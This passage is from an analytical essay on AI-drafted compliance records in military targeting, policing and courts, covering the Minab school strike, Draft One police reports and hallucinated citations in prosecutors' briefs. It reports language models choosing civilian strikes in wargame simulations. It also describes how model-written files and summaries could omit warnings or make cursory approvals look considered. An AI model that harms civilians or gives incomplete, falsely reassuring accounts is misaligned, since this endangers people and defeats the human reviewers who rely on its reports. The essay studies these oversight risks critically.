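| LLaMA-3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The only statistically significant difference in the number of civilian strikes was between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5. The models did not differ significantly in dual-use strikes. Six countries could take up to 252 actions in a simulation, so even for LLaMA-3.1, civilian strikes made up about 1.4 per cent of the maximum, which would still be an appalling rate for a military staff.

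Drinkall also gave each type of civilian or dual-use strike a casualty figure based on three real attacks, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average figure for the models' strikes rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. This rise is worrying in a tool that would be used most in a long war.

But the experiment was very different from the work of a targeting cell. The menu included "refugee camp" as a target, and the models were playing countries, some with aggressive aims, instead of advising a commander on the law. Drinkall counted every commercial airport as purely civilian, but under American doctrine a civilian runway can become a military objective if the enemy may need it to replace damaged military ones. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, are well behind today's best, and did not include Claude.

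The models wrote down their reasons for every choice, which Drinkall has saved for later analysis. These reasons may be the most useful part of his work for the study of compliance records. If the reasons for bombing a hospital read as well as the reasons for bombing an airbase, a reviewer couldn't rely on the prose to tell them apart.

### Minutes per target

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and 13,000 within a month. CSIS attributes the first thousand to the United States alone.

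The number of lawyers who reviewed the 1,000 targets is not public. If ten were on duty throughout the 24 hours, and one lawyer reviewed each target once, they would have had 14,400 minutes in total (10 × 24 × 60), or 14.4 minutes per target. That would have to cover reading the folder, asking questions and writing up the answer, with no breaks. Giving each target an hour would take 42 lawyers on duty at any time, or about 125 working eight-hour shifts.

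At this pace, there is a case for a drafting tool. If writing takes ten of the 14.4 minutes, the lawyer has 4.4 left for checking. A model that did the writing would more than triple that, provided the commander didn't use the time saved to add targets.

But the calculation only applies if the lawyers did all their work that day, so a thousand strikes in a day don't prove that the review was hasty. American commands keep target databases and folders for wars they might fight, and planners had long had reason to prepare for one with Iran. If the lawyers had already reviewed 900 of the targets and needed only five minutes each to confirm that nothing had changed, they would have 9,900 minutes left for the other 100, or 99 minutes each.

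The five minutes would have to include a real check, because an attack's legality depends on the circumstances when it takes place. Under the doctrine, the intelligence agencies should get another chance to raise concerns if considerable time has passed since validation. Confirming that an old target folder is still accurate is tedious and rarely reveals a problem, so staff would be tempted to let a model write the confirmation from the folder alone.

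After the first day, the pace fell to roughly 410 targets a day, which would give each of ten lawyers about 35 minutes per target. But the supply of prepared targets was presumably running down, and a new target needs much more work than one already prepared.

Vision of Humanity describes a far more ambitious goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, which would give ten lawyers splitting the reviews 36 seconds for each. Its evidence that the military has reached this goal is thin. In the quoted remark, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said that processes that once took hours or days now take seconds, but he did not mention legal review. Many tactical decisions are also unrelated to choosing a target.

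### Lavender and the twenty-second approval

The best-known account of very fast approvals comes from Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 reported on Lavender, an AI targeting system that rated people on how likely they were to be militants. Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that they spent about 20 seconds on some of the targets Lavender proposed, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) cites the story as evidence that the danger is more than hypothetical.

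The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition and the military's own rules.

The two accounts conflict over what the software did, but less over the checks, because the officers described what they did and the military described what its procedures require. An officer who listened for a male voice and then ticked "verified" would leave the same record as one who spent an hour on the intelligence. Ten officers spending 20 seconds on each target could check a thousand in 34 minutes, and every file could be complete.

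The magazine relied mainly on anonymous officers, whose experience may not have been typical. Lavender also wasn't a language model writing legal reviews. Human Rights Watch (2026) has investigated Israel's automated tools in Gaza and notes that only some of them use AI. The story is still relevant because approval had apparently become a formality before officers had a machine to write the reasons. A drafting model could add a page of case-specific reasoning to each 20-second approval, making the file look like a careful analyst's work.

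### Speed and rigour

CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", because people can use it to assign tasks and to check the labels that AI puts on images. But the Pentagon would have to count how often people check the labels, and how often they overrule the software, to know whether the analysis is still rigorous.

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, makes a better argument. He said that before such software existed, analysts spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Suppose a target used to take 100 minutes of staff time, including three minutes of analysis. If software did all the gathering, the same staff could handle ten times as many targets and still spend ten minutes analysing each one, more than three times as long as before.

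The result depends on keeping the same number of staff. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. By Cukor's figures, a staff cut of that size would reduce staff time per target from 100 minutes to one, a third of the time analysis alone used to get. This comparison is rough, since many of the 2,000 presumably weren't analysing targets. But the exercises show how few people might be left to notice a mistake.

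Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo, who study the law of war, have criticised the assumption that armies need this speed and argued that the speed may harm civilians. They also point out that people debating autonomous weapons tend to overlook decision-support systems, because a person still formally makes the decision. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported similar concerns in September from a hearing in Washington, held after the bombing of a school in the Iranian town of Minab.

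Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". His complaint is more about strategy than law, but the confusion he describes could also distort judgments of proportionality, which weigh civilian harm against military advantage. A commander who measures success by the number of targets may overstate the advantage of each one.

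The little evidence available about results doesn't favour Maven. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept, Shabibi (2026) examined early use of the technology in Somalia. Civilian harm rose after its introduction, and Shabibi found no evidence that it had reduced harm. The software may not have caused the rise, because the number and type of strikes may also have changed. The early system also lacked today's language models. Still, anyone who claims that faster targeting is also more careful should be able to support that claim with better figures.

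### Guidance and staffing for military lawyers

Official warnings about automated targeting predate the current language models. In their 2018 doctrine, the Joint Chiefs told planners to resist "the temptation to rely on automation for targeting expertise". Their example was weather data that passes from one machine to another. The final user may not know the data's weaknesses or whether a forecaster has reviewed it, and may base a risky decision on "inaccurate or expired information". The same could happen with an imagery summary that a model has passed from the folder to the brief.

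Judge advocates also have professional duties as lawyers, and the services base their rules of conduct largely on those of the American Bar Association. The association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in 2024, advises that lawyers who use generative AI remain responsible for the work, and that how much they must verify depends on the tool and the task. A strike review should therefore require a great deal of verification. But the opinion was written for ordinary legal practice, where a lawyer can look up a doubtful citation. It gives no guidance on how to verify a claim about who is in a distant building, or what to do when there are only minutes to check.

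The government has meanwhile weakened some of the offices that might insist on more time for legal review. In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to replace the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. That September, the Associated Press reported that he had approved sending up to 600 military lawyers to work as temporary immigration judges. Neither decision shows that targeting cells were short of lawyers in the Iran war, because the top lawyers don't review individual strikes and fewer than 600 lawyers may have been sent.

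The administration has also sought to close the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which develops training and doctrine to reduce civilian casualties, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. The law requires the Pentagon to have the centre, so closing it would require a vote in Congress. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told the magazine that a targeting system designed for fighting insurgents was unlikely to be useful against an opponent such as China, because of the pace and scale of such a war.

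Deptula has a point about time, since a staff that could watch one house for days in Afghanistan couldn't do so for thousands of targets. But a faster war leaves each lawyer less time to find what a draft omits, so the number of lawyers matters more. If two of the ten lawyers in the earlier example left and the target list stayed the same, the time for each review would fall from 14.4 minutes to about 11.5.

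## The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, American missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Officials who described an unpublished Pentagon investigation to reporters said that American records still listed the building as part of the base. Staff had reportedly been warned that the intelligence was out of date.

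The missiles seem to have hit their intended targets. Human Rights Watch (2026) found evidence of accurate guided weapons rather than malfunctioning strays. Accounts of the timing differ. Amnesty International (2026) cites American officials who said the air campaign began at 9.45am local time and a provincial governor who said the school was hit an hour later. A teacher who survived said the first missile landed at about 11.16. Staff had already begun calling parents to collect their children, but many families had half an hour or less to get there.

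### The death toll

The monitoring group Airwars (2026) lists at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Its earlier minimum was 152. In April the Minab prosecutor, Ebrahim Taheri, revised an earlier official toll of 168 to a final 156, made up of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old foetus.

Other reports give higher numbers. In March, Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165 deaths. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cited a figure of at least 175 from Iranian authorities. In July, Cohen's CNN report *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* quoted Iranian state media as saying that 168 children and 14 adults had died, a total of 182. That total may result from confusion, since 168 had earlier been the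 figure for adults and children together.

A spokesman for the Iranian parliament's health commission said that about 40 per cent of the bodies could not be identified at first, so the early counts were bound to be rough. The two counts based on lists of names differ by only one and are probably the best available.

### How the school stayed on the target list

On 19 September, the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV published *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg investigation citing officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. Erfan (2026) summarises the investigation at length in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration. The newsletter's headline names only AI as a cause, but its text also lists flawed intelligence, old satellite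 images and staff cuts alongside an overreliance on AI.

The trouble began with an outdated description. Satellite images from 2013 showed the school and the base in one compound, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). By 2016, a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance. Bloomberg found that by 2018 the images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

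The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) kept the old description in its database. The New York Times reported on 11 March that, according to the military's preliminary findings, Central Command had taken its coordinates from that entry. A US official and another person familiar with the targeting told The Washington Post (2026) that the initial investigation pointed to an American strike, and the paper reported that an intelligence error on the target list had probably caused it.

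The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019 in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. Bloomberg reported the same note, but this may not be independent confirmation. The Decoder mentions a DIA reply to Bloomberg, so Bloomberg may have written the Los Angeles Times article.

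The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. An analyst could therefore do the underlying check and write down the right answer, and the target's record would still be wrong.

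The staff preparing the strikes reportedly had another chance to catch the error. Three sources told CNN that the military's target-development platform contained alerts about old intelligence. *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026) recounts that senior officials received messages that the material behind the target list "needed to be re-vetted". Commanders approved the targets anyway. Two of the sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war. They said the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

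It isn't clear whether anyone asked the intelligence agencies to vet the target, a step that American doctrine leaves optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says that people would also have looked over the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they saw anything odd, they could have asked for computer-vision software to compare new images with old ones. But reviewers who had only the outdated information would have had little reason to ask.

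According to Bloomberg, nobody from the military's civilian-harm staff looked at the site. The Pentagon had cut those teams by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one.

### What officials have confirmed

Very little of this is official. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in early March that the government was investigating and that "we, of course, never target civilian targets", Michigan Public (2026) reported. By June the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base, according to Airwars. Central Command's Admiral Cooper acknowledged that "advanced AI tools" helped pick targets in the campaign but said that humans approved the strike, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*.

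President Trump first blamed Iran and claimed that it too had Tomahawks, the type of cruise missile involved. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore) cites munitions experts who said Iran does not have them. Trump later conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake was "possible". Iran's foreign ministry called the strike deliberate, but none of the reported findings support that.

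The accounts of the old database entry, the analyst's note and the ignored warnings all come from anonymous officials. The old entry is the best supported, because several news organisations reported it and the images show how such an entry could have become wrong. The analyst's note is plausible but may trace back to one newsroom. The claim about why commanders bypassed the warnings is the weakest, because it depends on two people whose role in the events is unknown. It is also the most serious, because a commander who knew the intelligence needed checking can't defend himself by saying the file looked sound.

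### The unpublished investigation

After an important strike, the military normally assesses the damage in three stages. The first two establish what the weapon hit, and staff finished them within a week of the Minab strike. In the third, analysts review all the relevant images and other intelligence. Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered this stage by early July, and that omitting it after such a notable strike was unprecedented. They linked the omission to events a year earlier, when a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites and the agency's director lost his job.

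A US official gave CNN a more innocent explanation. The official said that the strike clearly needed an independent inquiry, which replaced the third stage. An officer from outside Central Command led the inquiry and submitted findings in April. Central Command then needed more time, the official said, because the failures went back years. That may be true, but Central Command controlled the report on its own strike. It gave only a handful of officers access to the interviews, although other commanders who were still launching strikes might have learned from them.

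Cooper promised in May to publish the findings when the investigation was complete. On 13 July, Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand asked for them within a week (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Two months later, a United Nations fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was a war crime and said the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department said it did not consider the UN report credible.

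In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the Pentagon's report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The report had been nearly finished for months, according to that account, which Crust News relays in *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). As of early December 2026, there was no sign that the Pentagon had published it.

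### AI and the pace of the strikes

No published account attributes the strike to text written by a language model, or says that a model drafted any part of the school's target file. The building's database entry was also years older than the current models. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that the strike likely reflected a common human error in wartime. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but nobody has shown that the school was among them. The building was already in the database as a military site, so software wouldn't have been needed to find it.

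AI may still have contributed by speeding up the rest of the targeting process. Bloomberg reported that Maven cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes, and that the pace of the first day left staff far less time to finalise targets than in past conflicts. Checking whether a building is still a barracks takes much longer than adding it to a list. If commanders use faster software to approve more targets, analysts who work no faster than before fall behind on checking old entries.

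But commanders chose that pace and could have chosen a slower one with the same software. They could also have first struck the targets for which they had current intelligence and held back the rest. A shorter list would not necessarily have spared the school, because a naval base is an obvious target for the first day of a war. Fewer targets would have helped only if someone had used the extra time to look at the building again.

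The opposite view is that the military used too little automation, or the wrong kind. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare proposed targets with public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. Such a comparison might well have caught the error, because the school was visible in commercial satellite images and a fair amount of information about it was public.

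But the military reportedly had a warning already, and another might have failed too unless it was more useful than the first. In a hypothetical example, 400 of 1,000 targets, including the school, carry a warning that the intelligence on them is old. At three hours per target, 40 analysts working ten hours a day would need three days to check them all. A map comparison flags only 20 targets, again including the school, and the same analysts could check those in an hour and a half.

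A commander in a hurry is much more likely to wait an hour and a half than three days. A warning that a building appears on public maps as a school is also harder to dismiss than one that applies to two targets in five. The other 380 old entries would still need checking, because a map may miss a school that opened last year and won't show that families have moved into an empty barracks.

Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to spot outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Missing a problem because Maven did not flag it would be an error of omission, like those Skitka's students made when their aid gave no prompt. But in CNN's account, the software did give a warning. Both could be true if the alerts appeared in a different system from Maven, or if senior officers saw them and the staff relying on Maven did not. A better display would help staff who never saw the warning, but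 commanders who saw it and went ahead needed a rule that stopped them.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added features to re-examine the intelligence and "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed". Erfan treats this as close to an admission. Companies often add safeguards after accidents their products didn't cause, so the new features are weak evidence about blame, but they suggest that Palantir considered such a check feasible.

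Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that the command had no excuse for failing to verify the accuracy of its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for the work.

### The warning in a fluent file

A language model could have made the Minab warning easier to miss without inventing anything. It would have described the building as inside a Revolutionary Guards compound if given the database entry, and it could have added from the review history that analysts had examined the site several times. According to the Los Angeles Times, that was true, and readers would have found it very reassuring. The summary might have left out an alert about the age of the intelligence, particularly if the software stored the alert separately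 from the text the model was asked to condense.

The same model could have helped if its instructions had been to put doubts first. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, and a brief that opened with that fact would have been hard to approve without further checks. The model might also have found the 2019 note and compared it with the database entry if it could have reached the tool that held the note. But the tools weren't connected, so its draft would have sounded equally sure whether or not the note existed.

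If CNN's sources are right, the commanders who made the decision already knew about the warnings, so the wording of the file might have changed nothing that morning. It could matter more to an investigator afterwards, who would probably start by asking about any alert that was dismissed without explanation. A model could have supplied an explanation, perhaps that the site's military use had been stable for more than a decade, and a hasty dismissal would then look like a considered judgment.

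## Police reports, warrants and the courts that read them

Policing provides the clearest public evidence of what happens when software writes a compliance record. American police officers use language models to draft reports every day, and some officers disclose this at the bottom of the page. Outsiders can't read the target file for the school in Minab, but a police report usually reaches a prosecutor, a judge and often a defence lawyer.

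An arrest report has to show that the officer had good grounds for the arrest. The officer mostly checks those grounds at the scene, by sight, hearing and smell. The rest of the check is confirming that the finished report matches what happened.

### From the body camera to the report

Draft One, the best-known tool, comes from Axon, which makes Tasers and many of the body cameras American police wear. The software transcribes the camera's audio, and a language model turns the transcript into a narrative in the usual style of a police report, with marked gaps for details the transcript lacks. The officer fills these in, edits the text, confirms that it is accurate and moves it into the department's records system. Departments can turn on a setting that plants absurd sentences in the draft, which the officer has to remove. This catches officers who don't read the draft at all, but an absurd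 sentence is much easier to notice than a plausible mistake.

Because the tool works from sound, it can't record what an officer saw or smelled unless somebody said it aloud. It can also misinterpret the audio. Techdirt's *police reports* recounts a draft from Heber City, Utah, that had an officer turning into a frog, apparently because a Disney film was playing in the background. An officer would probably notice that error before signing. In 2024, prosecutors in King County, Washington, told police that they would not accept AI-drafted narratives and described a more worrying error, in which an otherwise excellent report mentioned an officer who was never at the scene.

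Truleo, a rival product, appears in the Arizona case below. According to the disclosure on that report, the facts came from the officer's own account. This should avoid mistakes caused by background noise, but the account's accuracy depends on the officer's memory, and the model still generates the wording.

### Time saved and quality gained

Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, has said that Draft One could "potentially free up 25% of an officer's time," which would be ten hours in a 40-hour week. Techdirt quotes the claim sceptically. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) describes the best test so far, a randomised trial with 85 patrol officers and 755 reports. AI assistance had no significant effect on how long the reports took. A comparison covering a full year and about 6,000 reports had the same result. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried the tool for three months and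 did not find the savings they had hoped for. A sergeant in Heber City, however, estimated that AI was saving him six to eight hours a week.

The time saved by AI drafting may depend on how much checking the officer does. Suppose a report on a 45-minute traffic stop takes half an hour to write by hand. If a model drafts it and the officer spends five minutes tidying the text, he saves 25 minutes. If he also watches all the footage at normal speed, the job takes 50 minutes, which is 20 minutes longer than writing the report by hand. A department that reports large time savings may have officers who used to write slowly or who aren't watching the footage.

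There is less evidence on quality. Axon, the vendor, reports that in its own blind test, AI-assisted narratives scored at least as well as those officers wrote alone on completeness, neutrality, objectivity, terminology and coherence. But the test rated the text, and a language model can write a coherent but false account of an event. A better test would compare each narrative with the footage and count the false statements and missing facts in both kinds of report.

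Even a department that wanted to check how carefully its officers edited the drafts might have struggled to do so. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reported in July 2025 that Draft One did not keep the original draft. Once the officer had copied the text out and closed the window, there was no record of which words came from the model and which from the officer. The remaining logs also made it hard to list every report the tool had helped write. Axon deliberately chose not to keep the drafts. EFF quoted an Axon product manager who said the company didn't want to "create more disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors.

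Keeping an AI draft matters more than keeping a human one, because the AI draft may contain a claim that the officer never made, and an officer who fails to notice the claim may later remember it as true. When a person writes every word, the earlier drafts contain only that person's own wording. Those drafts have never been kept systematically, and a defence lawyer could use every harmless edit to a saved draft to make an honest officer look shifty.

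### The Arizona release

According to the arrest report, at around 12.33am on 29 October 2026 a man drove down Interstate 10 in Phoenix at about 100 miles an hour. A state trooper stopped him, reported the smell of alcohol on his breath and open containers in the car, and counted six out of six signs of intoxication in roadside tests. The charges included driving under the influence (DUI).

*Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026) quotes in full the disclosure at the end of the trooper's statement. The disclosure said that Truleo had helped generate the report, that the content reflected the officer's own observations, and that "All facts and statements are based solely on the officer's account."

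At the first hearing, Daniel Fenzel, a commissioner of the Maricopa County Superior Court, had to decide whether there was probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe the man had committed the offence. Fenzel wrote that he was "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether generative AI had written the factual allegations. His examples of what it might have written included the officer's observations and signature. He therefore could not determine probable cause and released the suspect. Hatchett (2026) reported the ruling for the local television station ABC15 in *Maricopa County court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report*.

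ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026) reports that Fenzel left the charge open after the release and that the suspect did not turn up for the arraignment due on 12 November.

Raul Garcia, who represents the Arizona Department of Public Safety, told ABC News that troopers may use AI only to help write the narrative, and that the trooper remains the author. Before submitting a report, the trooper must compare the draft with the body-camera footage and other evidence, verify the times, names, locations and actions, and correct any errors. A supervisor must then review the report before it enters the official record. Nobody may use the tool without training.

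The policy Garcia described is good on paper, but nobody has said publicly whether the trooper watched the footage that night or whether a supervisor read the statement before it reached the court. The disclosure mentioned neither check. It included an assurance about where the facts came from, which the trooper could have given for any report. Confirmation that the trooper had compared the statement with the footage would have given Fenzel something to rely on.

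### Whether the court was right

If the trooper had deleted the disclosure, the statement would very probably have passed. Speed, smell, open containers and failed roadside tests are ordinary grounds for a DUI arrest. The disclosure didn't make any of them less likely to be true, yet the state lost its finding of probable cause because of it. Other officers could conclude that it is safer to leave the disclosure out, at least where no law requires it.

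Probable cause is also a low standard. In the earlier illustration, an inspector with a good record was still 80 per cent sure that someone had done the check, even after a model had made good records almost worthless as evidence. If a court were 80 per cent sure that the trooper had made these observations, that would normally be enough for probable cause. An unchecked report can also be accurate. The trooper was at the roadside and signed the statement, so any mistakes in a clumsy draft would have had to get past him when he read it.

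I think the best argument for Fenzel is that he wasn't supposed to use the 80 per cent figure. It describes how officers generally behave and has nothing to do with this stop. In a 1948 case about searches, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a "neutral and detached magistrate" must draw the inferences from the evidence rather than leave them to the officer. A magistrate who accepts a narrative because troopers are usually honest is letting the police draw the inference. If the text no longer reveals anything about what this trooper saw, the magistrate has no basis for drawing his own.

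That justifies asking for more evidence, but not necessarily treating the report as worthless. Someone could have asked the trooper to confirm under oath, by telephone if necessary, what he or she smelled and counted, which would have quickly settled the question about the signature. But first hearings are hurried, and it was the state's job to supply the evidence, so Fenzel may have had no practical way of getting it that day. The missed court date shows that the release had a harmful consequence.

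Fenzel handled a second case differently. On 12 November, police in the suburb of Gilbert arrested a woman after a domestic disturbance, and the officer disclosed using Draft One to generate the report, then reviewing and editing it. According to The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026), Fenzel found no probable cause for the most serious charge, aggravated assault. He gave an ordinary legal reason, that the narrative contained too little to show the alleged victim reasonably feared imminent injury. He found probable cause for two lesser charges but noted that the weight of the evidence was "limited" because he knew little about how much the AI had contributed.

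This seems the better approach, because the court gave the report less weight but still considered it. But the case also shows why the model's contribution matters. The police department stated that relatives alleged the woman had held a knife in front of someone's face. According to the narrative, she made no specific threats and did not move towards the alleged victim. Both accounts could be true. But if the sentence about threats came from the model's interpretation of a muddled recording, a felony charge may have failed because of it, and only the first draft would show that the sentence came from the model.

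The county's prosecutors had already emailed the police. Grigg (2026) obtained the email for ABC15 and reported on it in *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*. The email was dated 10 November, so it can't have been a response to the Gilbert arrest, although The Phoenix Focal presents it as following both decisions. The office's police liaison admitted that prosecutors didn't yet know exactly what judges wanted, and offered a template. Officers using it would declare that they had used AI "solely as an administrative writing aid" for grammar, organisation, formatting and clarity, that all the facts came from their own investigation, and that AI had not established facts or determined probable cause.

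The template gives a court more information than the trooper's disclosure did, but careful and careless officers would still paste in the same fixed paragraph. It may also be untrue for some tools, because software that turns a long recording into a page of narrative has to choose which facts to include, which goes well beyond grammar. After a few hundred identical disclosures, a judge would learn as little from the template as the surveillance court learned from the FBI's drop-down list.

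### Invented law in Nevada County

Prosecutors have also had problems with AI. In August 2025, lawyers for Kyle Kjoller, a man in jail in Nevada County, California, asked an appeals court to rule that his detention was unlawful. The district attorney's office opposed the request. Jenner & Block's *California Courts Send Clear Message AI Shortcuts Have Serious Consequences* reports that the office's brief cited eight cases, of which three did not exist and three others were nothing like the prosecutor's descriptions of them. The brief also relied on an irrelevant provision of the state constitution.

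The prosecutor first said she had been "going too fast in her research", and the office later called the mistakes "scrivener's errors", or slips of the pen. Civil Rights Corps, which represents Kjoller, says that two amended briefs still contained serious citation errors. The appeals court twice refused to consider sanctions. The law firm Horvitz & Levy reports that in January 2026 the California Supreme Court told the appeals court to make the office explain why it should not be sanctioned. The following month the office conceded that the citations bore "all the markings" of AI hallucinations, according to Civil Rights Corps' *Holding Prosecutors Accountable for Using Erroneous Legal Citations*.

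There were four such cases in two months. In August 2026 the appeals court moved to have a judge take evidence on what had happened and whether to punish the district attorney. Johnson (2026), in *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases*, describes a sworn declaration by Madison Maxwell, the former prosecutor who oversaw three of the four cases. She said her supervisor had urged staff to use AI without giving them a policy or training, and had refused to let her report the errors and apologise immediately. Maxwell was arguing against sanctions on herself, so she had good reason to blame the office. The office had not responded to her accusations when Johnson wrote.

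Maxwell said in her declaration that she still can't say with certainty which errors were her own. The admission is more believable because it reflects poorly on her. If the person who filed the documents can't separate her mistakes from the model's a year later, an investigator with only the final text has very little chance of doing so.

These errors were unusually easy to prove because anybody can look up a case. They still survived two amended briefs and two refusals by the court, and came to light only because Kjoller had lawyers who checked the citations and kept complaining. A poor defendant with an overworked lawyer might well have stayed in jail because of the first brief.

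### Laws on disclosure and drafts

Utah and California have passed laws on AI-written police reports. Utah's 2025 law, SB 180, requires a disclaimer in any report written wholly or partly by generative AI. The report's author must also certify that they have read it and checked its accuracy.

California's SB 524 goes further. It has been in force since 1 January 2026 and requires each police agency to have a policy with the following parts:

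- The report must name the AI program and state prominently that AI wrote all or part of it.
- The officer must sign to verify that he or she reviewed the report and that the facts are true.
- The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report.
- It must also keep an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any audio or video that went into the draft.

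Draft One, as EFF described it in 2025, could not have met the third requirement, so Axon had to change the product for California or leave its customers there breaking the law. The law applies only to police reports, so it would not have required Nevada County's prosecutors to keep drafts of their briefs.

The first two requirements add little evidence, since officers already sign their reports. The last two make concealment riskier, because an officer who removes the disclosure leaves a draft and a log that contradict the report. This reduces the perverse incentive seen in the Arizona case, but only if someone compares the logs with the reports.

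A retained draft also lets a reviewer see what the officer changed. If the draft placed an officer at the scene who wasn't there, and the signed version doesn't mention him, someone read the draft and caught the error. If an officer signed 200 drafts unchanged, a supervisor should probably ask why, though short reports of routine thefts may have needed no changes. A reviewer can't tell from the draft whether the officer watched the footage. An officer could also make a few cosmetic edits to each draft to look diligent, or ask a model to make them.

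### Three minutes per warrant

Requiring a judge to approve a search in advance ought to be a stronger safeguard, since the police can't go ahead without a signature. How much it protects people depends on how closely the judge reads the warrant application.

*Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) examines 33,465 warrant applications that Utah police filed electronically between March 2017 and January 2020. The system recorded when a judge opened and decided each application. The median review took three minutes, and one in ten took a minute or less. Judges approved more than 93 per cent of applications on first submission and more than 98 per cent eventually. De Figueiredo and colleagues concluded from the length of the documents that judges had skimmed or not finished reading at least half of the applications they approved.

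At an ordinary pace, a judge can read about 750 words in three minutes, with no time left to think about them. The actual reading times were probably shorter than recorded, because the clock kept running if a judge answered the phone. Judges told the researchers in interviews that some applications need little reading. Requests for a drunk driver's blood follow a pattern, others repeat standard passages, and some are resubmissions the judge has already seen. The result held when the researchers accounted for each of these explanations.

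The 98 per cent approval rate is harder to interpret, because it could mean that judges approve anything or that officers apply only when they have a good case. Nobody knows what share of the applications deserved approval, and the courts had not kept the text of the rejected ones for comparison. Some judges were 15 or 20 percentage points more likely to approve than colleagues in the same district, which is hard to explain by the quality of the applications alone. In a random sample of approved warrants, the researchers found some that were unconstitutionally vague, some with uncorroborated evidence and some with important errors that the judge had missed.

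Language models did none of this, and hasty review isn't new. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite a 1985 study in which researchers observed 84 warrant proceedings and found a median length of two minutes and 12 seconds. A study of nearly 250 drug warrants from San Diego in 1998 found stock phrases where there should have been specific facts. Utah's electronic system already supplied templates with standard wording, though officers had to write the facts themselves.

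Electronic applications made applying for a warrant easier for officers. Tech Policy Press' *Electronic Warrants Undermine Our Rights* argues that the trouble of going to a judge and answering questions used to discourage officers from applying without strong evidence. A model that writes the facts section removes most of the effort that remains. It also replaces stock phrases, which a skimming judge might recognise, with sentences about a particular house and suspect.

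A model could also help the judge check the application. It can scan the whole document in seconds and flag an uncorroborated informant or an address that differs between pages two and six. This would probably catch some of the bad warrants in the Utah sample, because vague wording and missing corroboration are visible in the text. Even an imperfect list of problems helps a judge who would otherwise have skimmed the application.

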